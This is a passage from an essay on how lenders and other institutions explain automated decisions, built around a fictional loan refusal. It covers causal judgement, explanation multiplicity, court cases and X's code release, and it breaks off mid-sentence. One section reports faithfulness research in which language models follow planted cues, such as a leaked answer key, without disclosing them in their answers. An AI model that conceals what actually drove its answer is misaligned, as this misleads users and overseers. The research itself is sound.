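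Alicke concluded that people exaggerate the causal role of those they want to blame. Hitchcock and Knobe doubted that this effect required blame, and tested it in a study with 3,422 participants, 327 of whom were professional philosophers or had doctorates in philosophy. In one story, a hospital patient can get a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The doctor signs although hospital policy forbids this use of the drug, and the patient recovers. People agreed more that the doctor's decision caused the recovery (3.9 out of 7) than that the pharmacist's did (2.5), although nobody is to blame for a recovery. In another story, a machine short-circuits because a red wire and a black wire both touch the battery, although only the black one is supposed to. People agreed more that the red wire caused the short circuit (4.9) than that the black one did (2.7). The philosophers showed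 the same pattern in both stories.

The two researchers conclude that the everyday concept of a cause helps people find suitable places to intervene. A student who fails a test would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten her teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second possibility is worth considering. Similarly, the sensible way to keep pens on the desk is to make the professor follow the rule against taking them, not to stop the assistant, who is allowed to take them.

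This makes selection useful, but it also brings in values, because people have to judge which part of a situation ought to change. The obvious remedy is to restore Ana's limit if the lender shouldn't have cut it, or for Ana to pay down her card if the cut was proper. A letter that names only "card utilisation" points to paying down the card. Hitchcock and Knobe also cite an experiment in which supporters and opponents of abortion made different causal judgements about acts intended to bring about the death of a fetus. This is close to the evidence needed, because the two groups differed in their values.

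### Whether people mean "cause" when they say it

Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argued in 2016 that the question put to participants in such experiments is ambiguous. "Did Smith cause the problem?" can be about what his action contributed or about whether he is accountable. Their five experiments supported the second reading. Judgements depended on whether the person had acted intentionally and knew of the rule, which matters for accountability but not for what an action physically brings about. If they are right, a broken rule changes how people understand the question, but not their beliefs about what produced what. The machine story is hard to explain this way, because people don't hold wires accountable.

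Justin Sytsma holds instead that responsibility is part of the ordinary meaning of "cause", so people who name the rule-breaker are using the word correctly. He repeated Alicke's study and found that people also thought the man with the cocaine was a worse driver, which would be a legitimate reason to hold him more responsible for a crash.

Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, tested this defence with rules that had no bearing on the harm. In their story, based on a real case, Mark is smoking at a music festival when his cigarette ignites coloured powder launched over the crowd as a special effect, and the fire injures people. In some versions he breaks a rule against smoking, breaks a rule against going topless, or ignores a request to wear a green cap for a world-record attempt. In the first experiment, each of the 195 participants whose answers counted read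 one version. In the second, 287 people compared a version with a rule and a version without one on the same page. The figures are the differences, in standard deviations, between how much of a cause Mark seemed when he broke a rule and when he broke none.

| Rule broken | One version each | Two versions side by side |
|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| No going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Wear a green cap | 0.45 | −0.04 |

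When participants saw the versions side by side, the effects of the two irrelevant rules were too small to distinguish from zero. More than 80 per cent of those who read about the green cap gave both men the same causal rating. Güver and Kneer interpret the effect of irrelevant rules as a bias, driven by a desire to blame, that people abandon when they can reflect. Their results also count against the theory that people judge causation simply by imagining the rule-breaker behaving properly, since the powder would have ignited whether or not Mark wore a cap.

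But the smoking ban still had a large effect in the second experiment, and only about a third of participants rated the two smokers equally. So on reflection, most people discarded the silly rules and kept the relevant one. Bias explains part of the influence of norms, but probably not all of it.

Danks, Rose and Machery, however, report experiments in which moral considerations did not influence some types of causal thinking. People may therefore be able to work out what depends on what without consulting their values, and use them when deciding what to call the cause. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, argues that psychological research supports both of Hart and Honoré's principles. If so, judges who appeal to common sense are following a real practice, but that practice may still depend on values.

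Miller notes that cognitive biases influence how people select causes. A lender that selected causes the same way could easily reproduce those biases, and it would have to decide whose rules counted as normal.

### Operator, software or company

Accidents involving automated systems have raised the same problem with much higher stakes. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes her on the loss of Air France flight 447. She found that the main causes lay in the interaction between the pilots and the automation, which no certification covered. The autopilot had not failed in any way that its certification counted as a malfunction, so the pilot was the only part of the system that could officially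 have failed.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The next day the local police chief suggested that the crash would have been hard to avoid because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. Attention then turned to the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* points out that the automated system had also failed to identify the person in front of it. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

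The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published a much longer list of causes in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking in automated mode and reduced the crew from two operators to one.

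The NTSB selected the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against inattention as contributing factors, and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB included the software's errors in its findings but did not name them in its statement of probable cause.

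The evidence could have supported a different ordering of the causes. Vasquez's phone use stands out when compared with the conduct of other people whose job is to watch the road, while Uber's decisions stand out when compared with those of other companies testing automated cars. The NTSB addressed its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of motor vehicle administrators, and none to operators, which suggests that it did not see operators as the most useful place to intervene. We would expect from Hitchcock and Knobe's theory that the named cause would also be the target for change, but here the two were largely different.

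Experiments with invented incidents show how readily ordinary people change what they identify as the cause. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes a user whose AI system makes money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses.

| What happened | AI | User |
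|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| User told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| AI chose both the goal and the method | 78.1 | 48.0 |

In the first version, participants thought the losses depended about equally on the user and the AI, but they still rated the user as more of a cause. Their ratings therefore reflected more than dependence. When the researchers swapped the roles, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even if the AI had performed the same action in the other story. When the story mentioned the developer, participants rated the developer as highly causal and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI.

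That last result matters for explanations because whether the company appears in the story changes how much causation people assign to the individual. Other studies suggest that a machine's involvement doesn't reliably reduce the blame placed on its operator. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports that people held a human more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations while an AI system left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Narrowing their options did not change how responsible they considered the AI or its developer. The evidence is mixed, however. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one driving study in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when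 both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

A loan officer could end up in Vasquez's position. If the lender tells Ana that "a member of staff reviewed and confirmed the decision", she may conclude that the officer refused her, even if the officer had no power to change the pass mark or undo the limit cut.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could test whether values affect causal beliefs or only the use of the word "cause" by keeping the facts and the comparison fixed and changing a rule. They would then ask questions that are clearly not about accountability, such as whether Ana would pass if the lender restored her limit. If the answers stayed the same while people's choice of "the cause" changed, the result would favor Samland and Waldmann's side. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* uses another promising design, in which mock jurors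 divide the fault for a harm twice, first with the AI as an option and then without it. If they assign a person more fault the second time, they do so even though that person's conduct has not changed.

A separate test could show whether institutions can draw the line neutrally. Researchers could take people who disagree about whether limit cuts are fair and ask them why the lender refused Ana now when it would have approved her three months ago. If Mackie and Hesslow are right, both groups should be able to agree that the cut explains the difference. They might still disagree about whether the lender owed her an answer to that question or only to one about the five factors. No experiment can resolve that disagreement, because it concerns what lenders owe applicants.

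The most defensible position is therefore that what the refusal depended on is a matter of fact, and so is what made the difference, once someone has chosen the comparison. Choosing the comparison for someone else is partly a value judgement when the chooser's own conduct is at issue. One question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* is whether legal criteria for causes are both objective and suited to fixing responsibility. A lender can't be trusted to meet both demands when it decides which of its own acts are causes and which are background conditions.

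An explanation can state what the score depended on and let the reader decide whether to call it a cause or a background condition, such as "You would have scored 100 if we had not reduced your card limit in March." Mill and Lewis could both accept that sentence, and so could a lender that considers the cut entirely justified. The lender could add its reasons for the cut, which Ana could then dispute.

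A list of principal reasons ranks causes as well as stating them, which is another argument for not letting lenders choose the method. Hitchcock and Knobe mention one possible standard, proposed by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, under which the cause of a harm is whoever could have avoided it at the least cost. The lender would probably come first under that rule, since it could have left its own recent limit cut out of Ana's score more easily than she could have found 15 points elsewhere. Lenders would object to the rule, but they would at least have to say what should replace it.

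## How much freedom an explainer has to choose among true explanations

A lender that may choose how to rank causes can do little harm if each refusal has only one or two correct explanations. If there are hundreds, the lender can probably find one that suits it. The number of correct explanations for Ana's refusal depends on what counts as a separate explanation.

She needed 15 more points. Counting in whole points, there are 1,185 ways to add exactly 15 to her five scores without exceeding a maximum, and each gives a true counterfactual. Most of them differ trivially. For example, one adds 8 points for income and 7 for card utilisation, and another does the reverse. If the lender names only the factors that have to improve, and includes none that could stay as it is, four explanations remain, three of which don't mention her card. The four match the actual causes under Halpern and Pearl's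 definition. One is income alone, another is card utilisation alone, and the other two pair length of employment with either recent applications or the age of her credit file.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) counted explanations in a similar way on real data. It took 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a lending platform, and trained a model on 70 per cent of them to predict default from 12 factors. A simulated lender refused anyone whose predicted risk was above 23 per cent. An explanation was a set of factors that would reverse the refusal if changed to their average values, with every factor in the set needed for the reversal. One refusal had 6 explanations and another had 15. The lender could tell the first applicant that the loan was too large, or that a low income and a short credit history had together caused the refusal.

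### Defending a decision either way

In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) tested how far an explainer could go in defending whatever its system decided. They used records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial tool called COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending. They set aside 1,235 people as test cases and searched the other 4,937 records for usable justifications.

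A justification consisted of one or two facts about the defendant, such as the current charge and the number of juvenile convictions, and a claim that people who shared those facts had reoffended significantly more or less often than defendants in general. Anyone could check the claim in the public records. The researchers excluded race, sex and age from the justifications.

The study found that an explainer could have defended either a "high risk" or a "low risk" label for the same person in 846 of the 1,235 test cases, or 68 per cent. It then counted how many decisions of four different systems an explainer could defend.

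| How the system labelled people | Decisions with a usable justification |
|---|---|
| COMPAS predictions | 91.5% |
| By race | 88.2% |
| With perfect knowledge of who reoffended | 91.7% |
| At random | 83.2% |

Allowing three facts instead of two barely changed these figures.

The justifications were true of the past records, but they did not describe how the systems worked. The random system used none of the facts cited to justify its labels. The search also ran many significance tests without correcting for their number, so some of the patterns were probably flukes. An American lender couldn't legally defend itself this way, because the reasons it gives must be factors it actually considered. The experiment therefore gives a good idea of how much freedom an explainer has when its reasons don't have to reflect how the model works, but it overstates the freedom of an explainer that follows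 the credit rules.

### Correct calculations that disagree

Reasons taken from the model itself can also conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen two methods explain the same prediction differently. The researchers then compared six popular methods on several kinds of model and data. With a neural network trained on seven factors from the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders. Disagreements tended to be worse on German credit data, which had 20 factors, and worse still on news articles, where every word was a factor.

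Some of this is inaccuracy, since one of the six methods, LIME, replaces the model with a simpler approximation. But other methods calculate different quantities, and each can do so correctly. The gradient measures how much a tiny change in each factor would change the score. It ranks all five factors in Ana's table equally, because an extra point on any of them raises her score by one point. Another method multiplies the gradient by the factor's actual value, which puts the age of her credit file first, with 22 points, even though it helped her. SHAP compares each factor with a reference group, and it puts length of employment first if that group is all applicants.

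Krishna and her colleagues also showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose one version of SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the value in only 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how new the method was. Another third amounted to saying that the explanation matched their intuition, but choosing on that basis makes it hard to discover that a model works differently than expected. Fourteen participants, a very small group with no reason to mislead anyone, had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used a personal rule of thumb, five described no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

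### Explainers with something to lose

A lender that has refused someone has a reason to choose the explanation that suits it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team looking for faults in its own model, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and the recipient want different things. In the German credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant. They argue that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason, so an outsider can't show that a convenient explanation is wrong.

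They also found that the explainer has some freedom before anyone applies, through the choice of model. On a set of medical data, two types of model agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. A lender could therefore choose, from several equally accurate models, the one with the least awkward explanations. It couldn't tailor that choice to Ana, but it could avoid mentioning a particular topic in most of its letters.

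Ana has four minimal explanations, so there is no single true reason in her case. An examiner can still comment on the lender's choice, because anyone with the points table can prove that more time in her job would not have been enough on its own.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, compare the explainer's search to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mainly because of age. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more. A bank that prefers to give advice people can act on will send the second explanation and leave out the first, which might have supported a complaint.

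The bank may mean well, since many researchers recommend this kind of advice. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that it can also shift responsibility. They imagine a landlord whose building broke the fire regulations. After a fire, the landlord tells the tenants that it would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and installed fountains there instead. Telling Ana to pay down her card without mentioning who cut the limit shifts responsibility in the same way, though less absurdly.

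They would prefer explanations to aim at understanding by putting the core factors first, whether or not the person can change them. They don't settle how to identify these factors. They suggest, among other things, looking for factors that stay important across many people's explanations, but a factor that matters for most applicants may not be the one that mattered for Ana.

### Five kinds of counterfactual

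In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove that there are at least five kinds of counterfactual explanation, with different guarantees. They start from nine axioms, which are properties an explanation method might have, and work out which combinations are possible. Most other researchers in this area treat counterfactual explanations as one kind and argue about which to prefer.

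A necessary reason is a part of the actual case that would have to change to get a different decision. A sufficient reason is a set of values that would have led to a different decision. The table shows the five kinds for Ana's case, assuming that the lowest score on each factor is zero.

| Kind | What it promises | Ana's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Nobody without these values gets this decision | None exists |
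| Sceptical necessary | Any change to all of these values, with the rest fixed, reverses the decision | None exists, because her scores could also fall |
| Global sufficient | Everybody with these values gets a different decision | Income 40, utilisation 30, recent applications 18, age of file 22 |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, using only values she does not have now | Income 40, employment 24, utilisation 30, age of file 25 |
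| Credulous sufficient | These new values reverse the decision if the rest stays fixed | Income 35 |

Nearly all existing methods produce credulous explanations, which give the weakest guarantee. One example is "With 15 more points for income, she would have had the loan." This fails if she raises her income by taking a new job that lowers her points for employment.

Amgoud and Cooper also prove that any method that always finds an answer of this kind is equivalent to ranking the candidates and returning those at the top. An explainer that uses such a method therefore has a ranking, whether or not it publishes one. Another of their theorems shows that no method can always give an answer that consists of facts about the actual case and guarantees that any change to them would reverse the decision. Ana's case has no such answer. A regulator has to decide which property matters most, and a law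 that requires only "a counterfactual" leaves that decision to the lender.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

Organisations can also ask a language model to make a decision and then explain it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes unsound explanations, which cite factors that had no influence, from incomplete ones, which omit factors that did. In its example, a model compares a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and strongly favours the woman. If sex affected the answer, an explanation that mentions only personality and skills is incomplete, even if they affected it too.

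Researchers test for this by adding a cue to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had influenced its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. He gave each one 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with cues that pointed to a wrong answer. One cue was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was a claim that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer in the cue.

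Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the cue. Young also searched for related keywords, separately in the reasoning and in the final answer a user would see. These are the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Reasoning acknowledged the cue (judge) | Keywords in reasoning | Keywords in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
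| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The other four models scored between 56 and 63 per cent on the judge's measure. Rates also varied by type of cue. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before only 36 per cent of the time.

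The rates depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same cases differently raised the overall rate from 70 to 83 per cent. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is almost double the earlier one, probably in part because his cues were more explicit. He interprets the gap between reasoning and answers as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so his results are better evidence that readers can't rely on the final answer to include what changed it.

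There has been some progress. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length mention cues significantly more often than other models do. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026), a study of six frontier models, is less encouraging, though it did not test hidden cues. The researchers had the models judge which text a teenager had written, then revealed the truth and asked for an explanation. The models blamed the text or the set-up only four times in 603 sessions, but the model that described its bias most fluently was also the most influenced by it.

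Ana's lender can look up the limit cut and has a motive to leave it out, but a language model may omit a cause without choosing to. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. If so, a model has no list of known causes to choose from and couldn't comply with an order to disclose everything, though the lender could. The paper adds that asking for reasons may affect the decision.

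A lender that used a language model could still choose which explanation to give. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that explanations can differ substantially between equally accurate models, or after seemingly irrelevant changes to the prompt. The lender could try one prompt after another until the stated reasons looked harmless. To find out which information actually affected the decision, it would have to remove each piece in turn and run the decision again.

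### What narrows the choice

The Lending Club experiment gives direct evidence that fixing the foil in advance limits an explainer's choice. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced the average applicant with an approved applicant whose file was otherwise similar, the refusals with 6 and 15 explanations had one each. The size of the loan had been enough to explain both refusals, but with the new foil only low income explained them.

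Ana's explanation also depends on the foil. If the lender replaces her scores with the averages for people who just passed, the only minimal explanation is income and utilisation together. If it uses the averages for all applicants, the only minimal explanation is employment and utilisation together. Once the foil is set, the lender has almost no choice among explanations, so it matters a great deal who sets it. A regulator could set it for every lender.

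A lender could limit its freedom to choose among true explanations by publishing how it ranks reasons, much as many social scientists guard against p-hacking by publishing their plan of analysis before they see the data. Anyone with access to the model could then check whether a letter followed the rule. The case for this is mainly theoretical, and the rule would have to be very specific. In an artificial example from Bordt and colleagues, changing the reference group for SHAP moves nearly all the importance from one factor to another, so a lender that published only the name of its method would keep most of its freedom.

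**A duty to list every sufficient change** would remove the choice entirely. Ana's list would take four lines, but a list of more than 100 counterfactuals would be much less useful to an applicant. Listing them all may also be impractical for complicated models, since Amgoud and Cooper prove that finding even one counterfactual of most kinds can be computationally hard. Lenders with simple models could send applicants the whole list, and others could give examiners as much of it as they can compute.

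Zhou and Joachims tested whether auditors could recognise a racist system if every decision and justification were public. They measured how often the people whom a justification fitted had received the same decision. The figure was 67 per cent for the COMPAS predictions and 61 per cent for the system that decided by race, too small a gap for an auditor to recognise the racist system. Auditors did better when they wrote their own justifications and allowed them to mention race. The figure then rose from 62 to 92 per cent for the racist system, but only from 67 to 69 per cent for COMPAS.

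That second test needed a log of decisions but not of explanations. Bordt and colleagues similarly advise examiners to ignore the explanations and test the system directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination, but an examiner who wants to know whether a lender picks its reasons selectively still needs the letters that state those reasons.

**Follow-up questions.** When Ana asks "Would more time in my job have been enough?", she supplies the foil herself, and the lender has only one correct answer to give. A right to ask a few such questions would give applicants a small share of the access that examiners have. There is indirect evidence that this would help. In the negotiation exercise with the faulty computer, buyers learned about the fault only if they asked. If a language model made the decision, the lender should answer by rerunning the model with the changed detail, not by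 asking it what it would have decided.

### Comparing the reasons given with the reasons available

An audit could measure how much freedom lenders have and how they use it. The auditor would take a random sample of refusals, work out every minimal explanation for each, and compare the results with the refusal letters. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reported on only four refused loans, too few to show whether 6 or 15 explanations is typical. If most refusals had only one or two, the critics would have much less to worry about.

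The auditor could then check whether the lender chose explanations that favoured itself. Suppose high utilisation could explain the refusals of 500 customers whose limits the lender had cut and 500 who had simply spent more. If the letters mentioned utilisation to 300 of the spenders but only 100 of the customers with cut limits, the lender would need to explain the difference. A rule that used only the five scores would not take the cuts into account, so it could produce such a gap only if the two groups also differed on their other scores.

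The auditor would need the lender's account records as well as its model, to see whose limits the lender had cut. For decisions by a language model, the auditor would remove one piece of information at a time from the input and compare what changed the decision with the model's stated reasons. A lender could run most of these checks itself, since it already has the model, the letters and the account records.

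## Whether publishing source code and model weights serves accountability better

An auditor who checks refusal letters against the model must get access from the lender, by agreement or by order. Publishing the model would give everyone access. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* proposes publishing the source code, variable weights and anonymised training data of software that informs criminal sentences. A lender that published its system could still choose which reasons to give in Ana's letter, but outsiders could work out which other reasons it might have given.

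### What each part of a system reveals

Publishing "the algorithm" can mean several things. In the notation of Wachter and her co-authors, a model's output is $f_w(x)$, and a lender approves the loan if

$$f_w(x)\ge t$$

Nobody can reproduce a decision without the function $f$ from the source code, the weights $w$, the applicant's data $x$, and the pass mark $t$.

Ana's lender could keep its points table and pass mark in a separate file. Its code would then look up five numbers, add them and compare the total with a sixth. The same code would produce a refusal with one table and an approval with another, so the code alone can't show why she scored 85.

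| Part | In Ana's case | With a large neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The lender adds up five scores and compares the total with a pass mark | The order of the arithmetic, but almost nothing about who passes |
| Weights or points table | How many points each record earns | Billions of numbers that an expert can run but not simply read |
| Training data | The past loans behind the points | The past cases the network learned from, and who is missing from them |
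| Inputs | Her five records, with any errors | The same, though there may be hundreds |
| Decision log | Which table and pass mark the lender used that day | Which version of the network it used |

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that the code of a machine-learning system shows only how the system learns, not the rule it learned from its data. The weights contain that rule, but having them is not enough to understand it. Hilton's group had the weights of a network with only 432 parameters and still could not fully explain the network.

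### Secret software in court

Some of the best evidence for disclosure comes from American criminal cases. New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that estimated how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA pointed to a suspect. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to show the source code to the defence in *United States v. Johnson*. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations, which its users would not necessarily have known. The judge later made the code public at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. The office stood by the tool, and the discovery didn't prove that any defendant was innocent, but it revealed a step that defence lawyers could hardly have challenged before.

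In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered another DNA program, TrueAllele. Its developer had objected that the program contained about 170,000 lines of code, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. The court still ordered access for the defence, under a protective order limiting what defence experts could do with the code. The judges noted that reviewers had found faults in other DNA programs, including New York's. The ruling let the defence look for errors in TrueAllele but did not establish that there were any.

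A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool that Zhou and Joachims later studied. The company that made COMPAS treated its weighting of the factors as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check the answers and public records used in his score, and partly because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court required future reports to warn judges that the company did not disclose how it weighed the factors.

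Loomis was in roughly the same position as Ana would be if she could see her five records but not the points assigned to them. She might spot a wrong record, but she couldn't show that she was denied the loan because of it.

Houston's school district used scores from a private company's program to help decide which teachers to dismiss, and the teachers could not verify the calculations. In 2017 a federal judge let a group of teachers go forward with a due process claim, although the software stayed secret. He thought the proper remedy would be to stop relying on secret scores for such decisions, which would leave the company's trade secrets intact. The district later settled. Arguments about disclosure often overlook this option of letting the owner keep its secret but forbidding others to make serious decisions with it.

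### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

European law gives the person affected by an automated decision a right to an explanation, and has a court or regulator review any information the company claims is a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, which indicated very good credit.

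An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The company gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. When she challenged this, a second court appointed an expert, who said she needed at least:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data earned the same value.

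The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. Together, these items would come close to a complete account of the computation, with other people's results for comparison.

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. But the judges held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. They suggested that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

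Ana's lender could give such an account by telling her that 15 more points for income would have got her the loan. It would also have to make clear which of her personal data it had used. The judgment rules out sending a formula instead of an explanation, but a lender can still add its points table, and a short table like Ana's might well help.

The Austrian customer's main problem, however, was that the company's account contradicted the refusal. A counterfactual calculated from the wrong profile would have misled her just as badly. To address this, the judges required the company to explain any difference between the profile behind the refusal and the result it had sent her.

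The Court of Justice also made it harder for companies to withhold explanations by citing trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow this blanket rule.

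This is a sensible division of labour, but it depends on whether the authority is willing and able to examine the system. Authorities can already demand all the information they need from a company, whether or not it claims secrets. Without an investigation, a customer who receives a plausible but false explanation may never learn that it is false.

### What X published

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has released much of the code that chooses posts for users' feeds. When it first did so in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, promised that outsiders could determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

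Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, tested what outsiders could learn from the September 2025 version of the code, which had about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to what produced it. They used Claude models to help search the code and checked every claim about the code themselves. Such tools weaken the objection in *Pickett* that a program is too long to read.

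Suppose X is considering whether to show a user a reply from someone they don't follow who has a paid blue checkmark. The researchers could tell from the code that X would drop the reply if it was more than 48 hours old. By default, the code also multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because the user doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, leaving 56 per cent of the original score. But X can change these values without changing the code, and the original score comes from a model that was not in the release.

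The researchers found 13 places where the running code relied on something X had not published. One involved the 30 ranking weights, which determine how much a predicted like, reply or other reaction counts. The published code set them all to zero, and X kept the real values elsewhere.

The researchers still learned some important things from the code. The 2023 version multiplied the scores of authors with blue checkmarks by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 version dropped these multipliers but passed checkmark status to the ranking model, with unknown effects. It could also label posts as left, right or neutral and record how many of each a user saw, although nothing in the release used the labels for ranking. The recording was off by default, and the researchers couldn't tell whether X had turned it on.

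The release could also mislead careful readers. It included old code that the new system never ran, with 36 references to settings that the release did not define. If the researchers had not checked which code was in use, they would have reported on mechanisms that X had abandoned.

X published a rewritten system in January 2026. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers still lacked the trained model, the training data and the ranking weights, which X had withheld "for security reasons". Later releases filled some of these gaps. In May, X (2026) added a small trained model so that outsiders could run the system from start to finish. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the 13 August release added the working ranking weights and the code that filters posts. Copying a link to a post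 counted 40 times as much as liking it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the weight for replies had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0.

These ranking weights are different from the weights inside the model. X calculates a post's score as

$$\text{score}=\sum_i v_i\,P_i$$

where $v_i$ is the ranking weight for a reaction and $P_i$ is the model's estimate of how likely the user is to react that way. If the model predicts a 2 per cent chance of a reply, a weight of 5.0 adds 0.1 to the score. Anyone can now see which reactions X rewards. To explain why one user saw one post, they would also need the model that made the predictions and the user's data.

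Outsiders would also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to open the company's entire codebase, although Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, notes that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk also said that X would invite third parties to verify that the running system matched the public code, which outsiders cannot confirm from the published code alone.

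### Proving that a secret rule was followed

Kroll, Barocas and colleagues argue that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability. It isn't sufficient because most people can't read code, and even experts struggle to predict what a program will do. Systems also change, and if a system learns from every decision, any published version is immediately out of date. Nor does publishing a rule prove that anyone followed it. In a computerised lottery, for example, the operator could rerun the program until a friend won. The published code would be genuine, but nobody could tell from it that the draw was unfair.

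They think publication is often unnecessary because an organisation can prove things about a system while keeping it secret. Their method combines two cryptographic tools. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it comes with an opening key. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the organisation can't later pass off a different file as the original. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it.

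Ana's lender could use them as follows.

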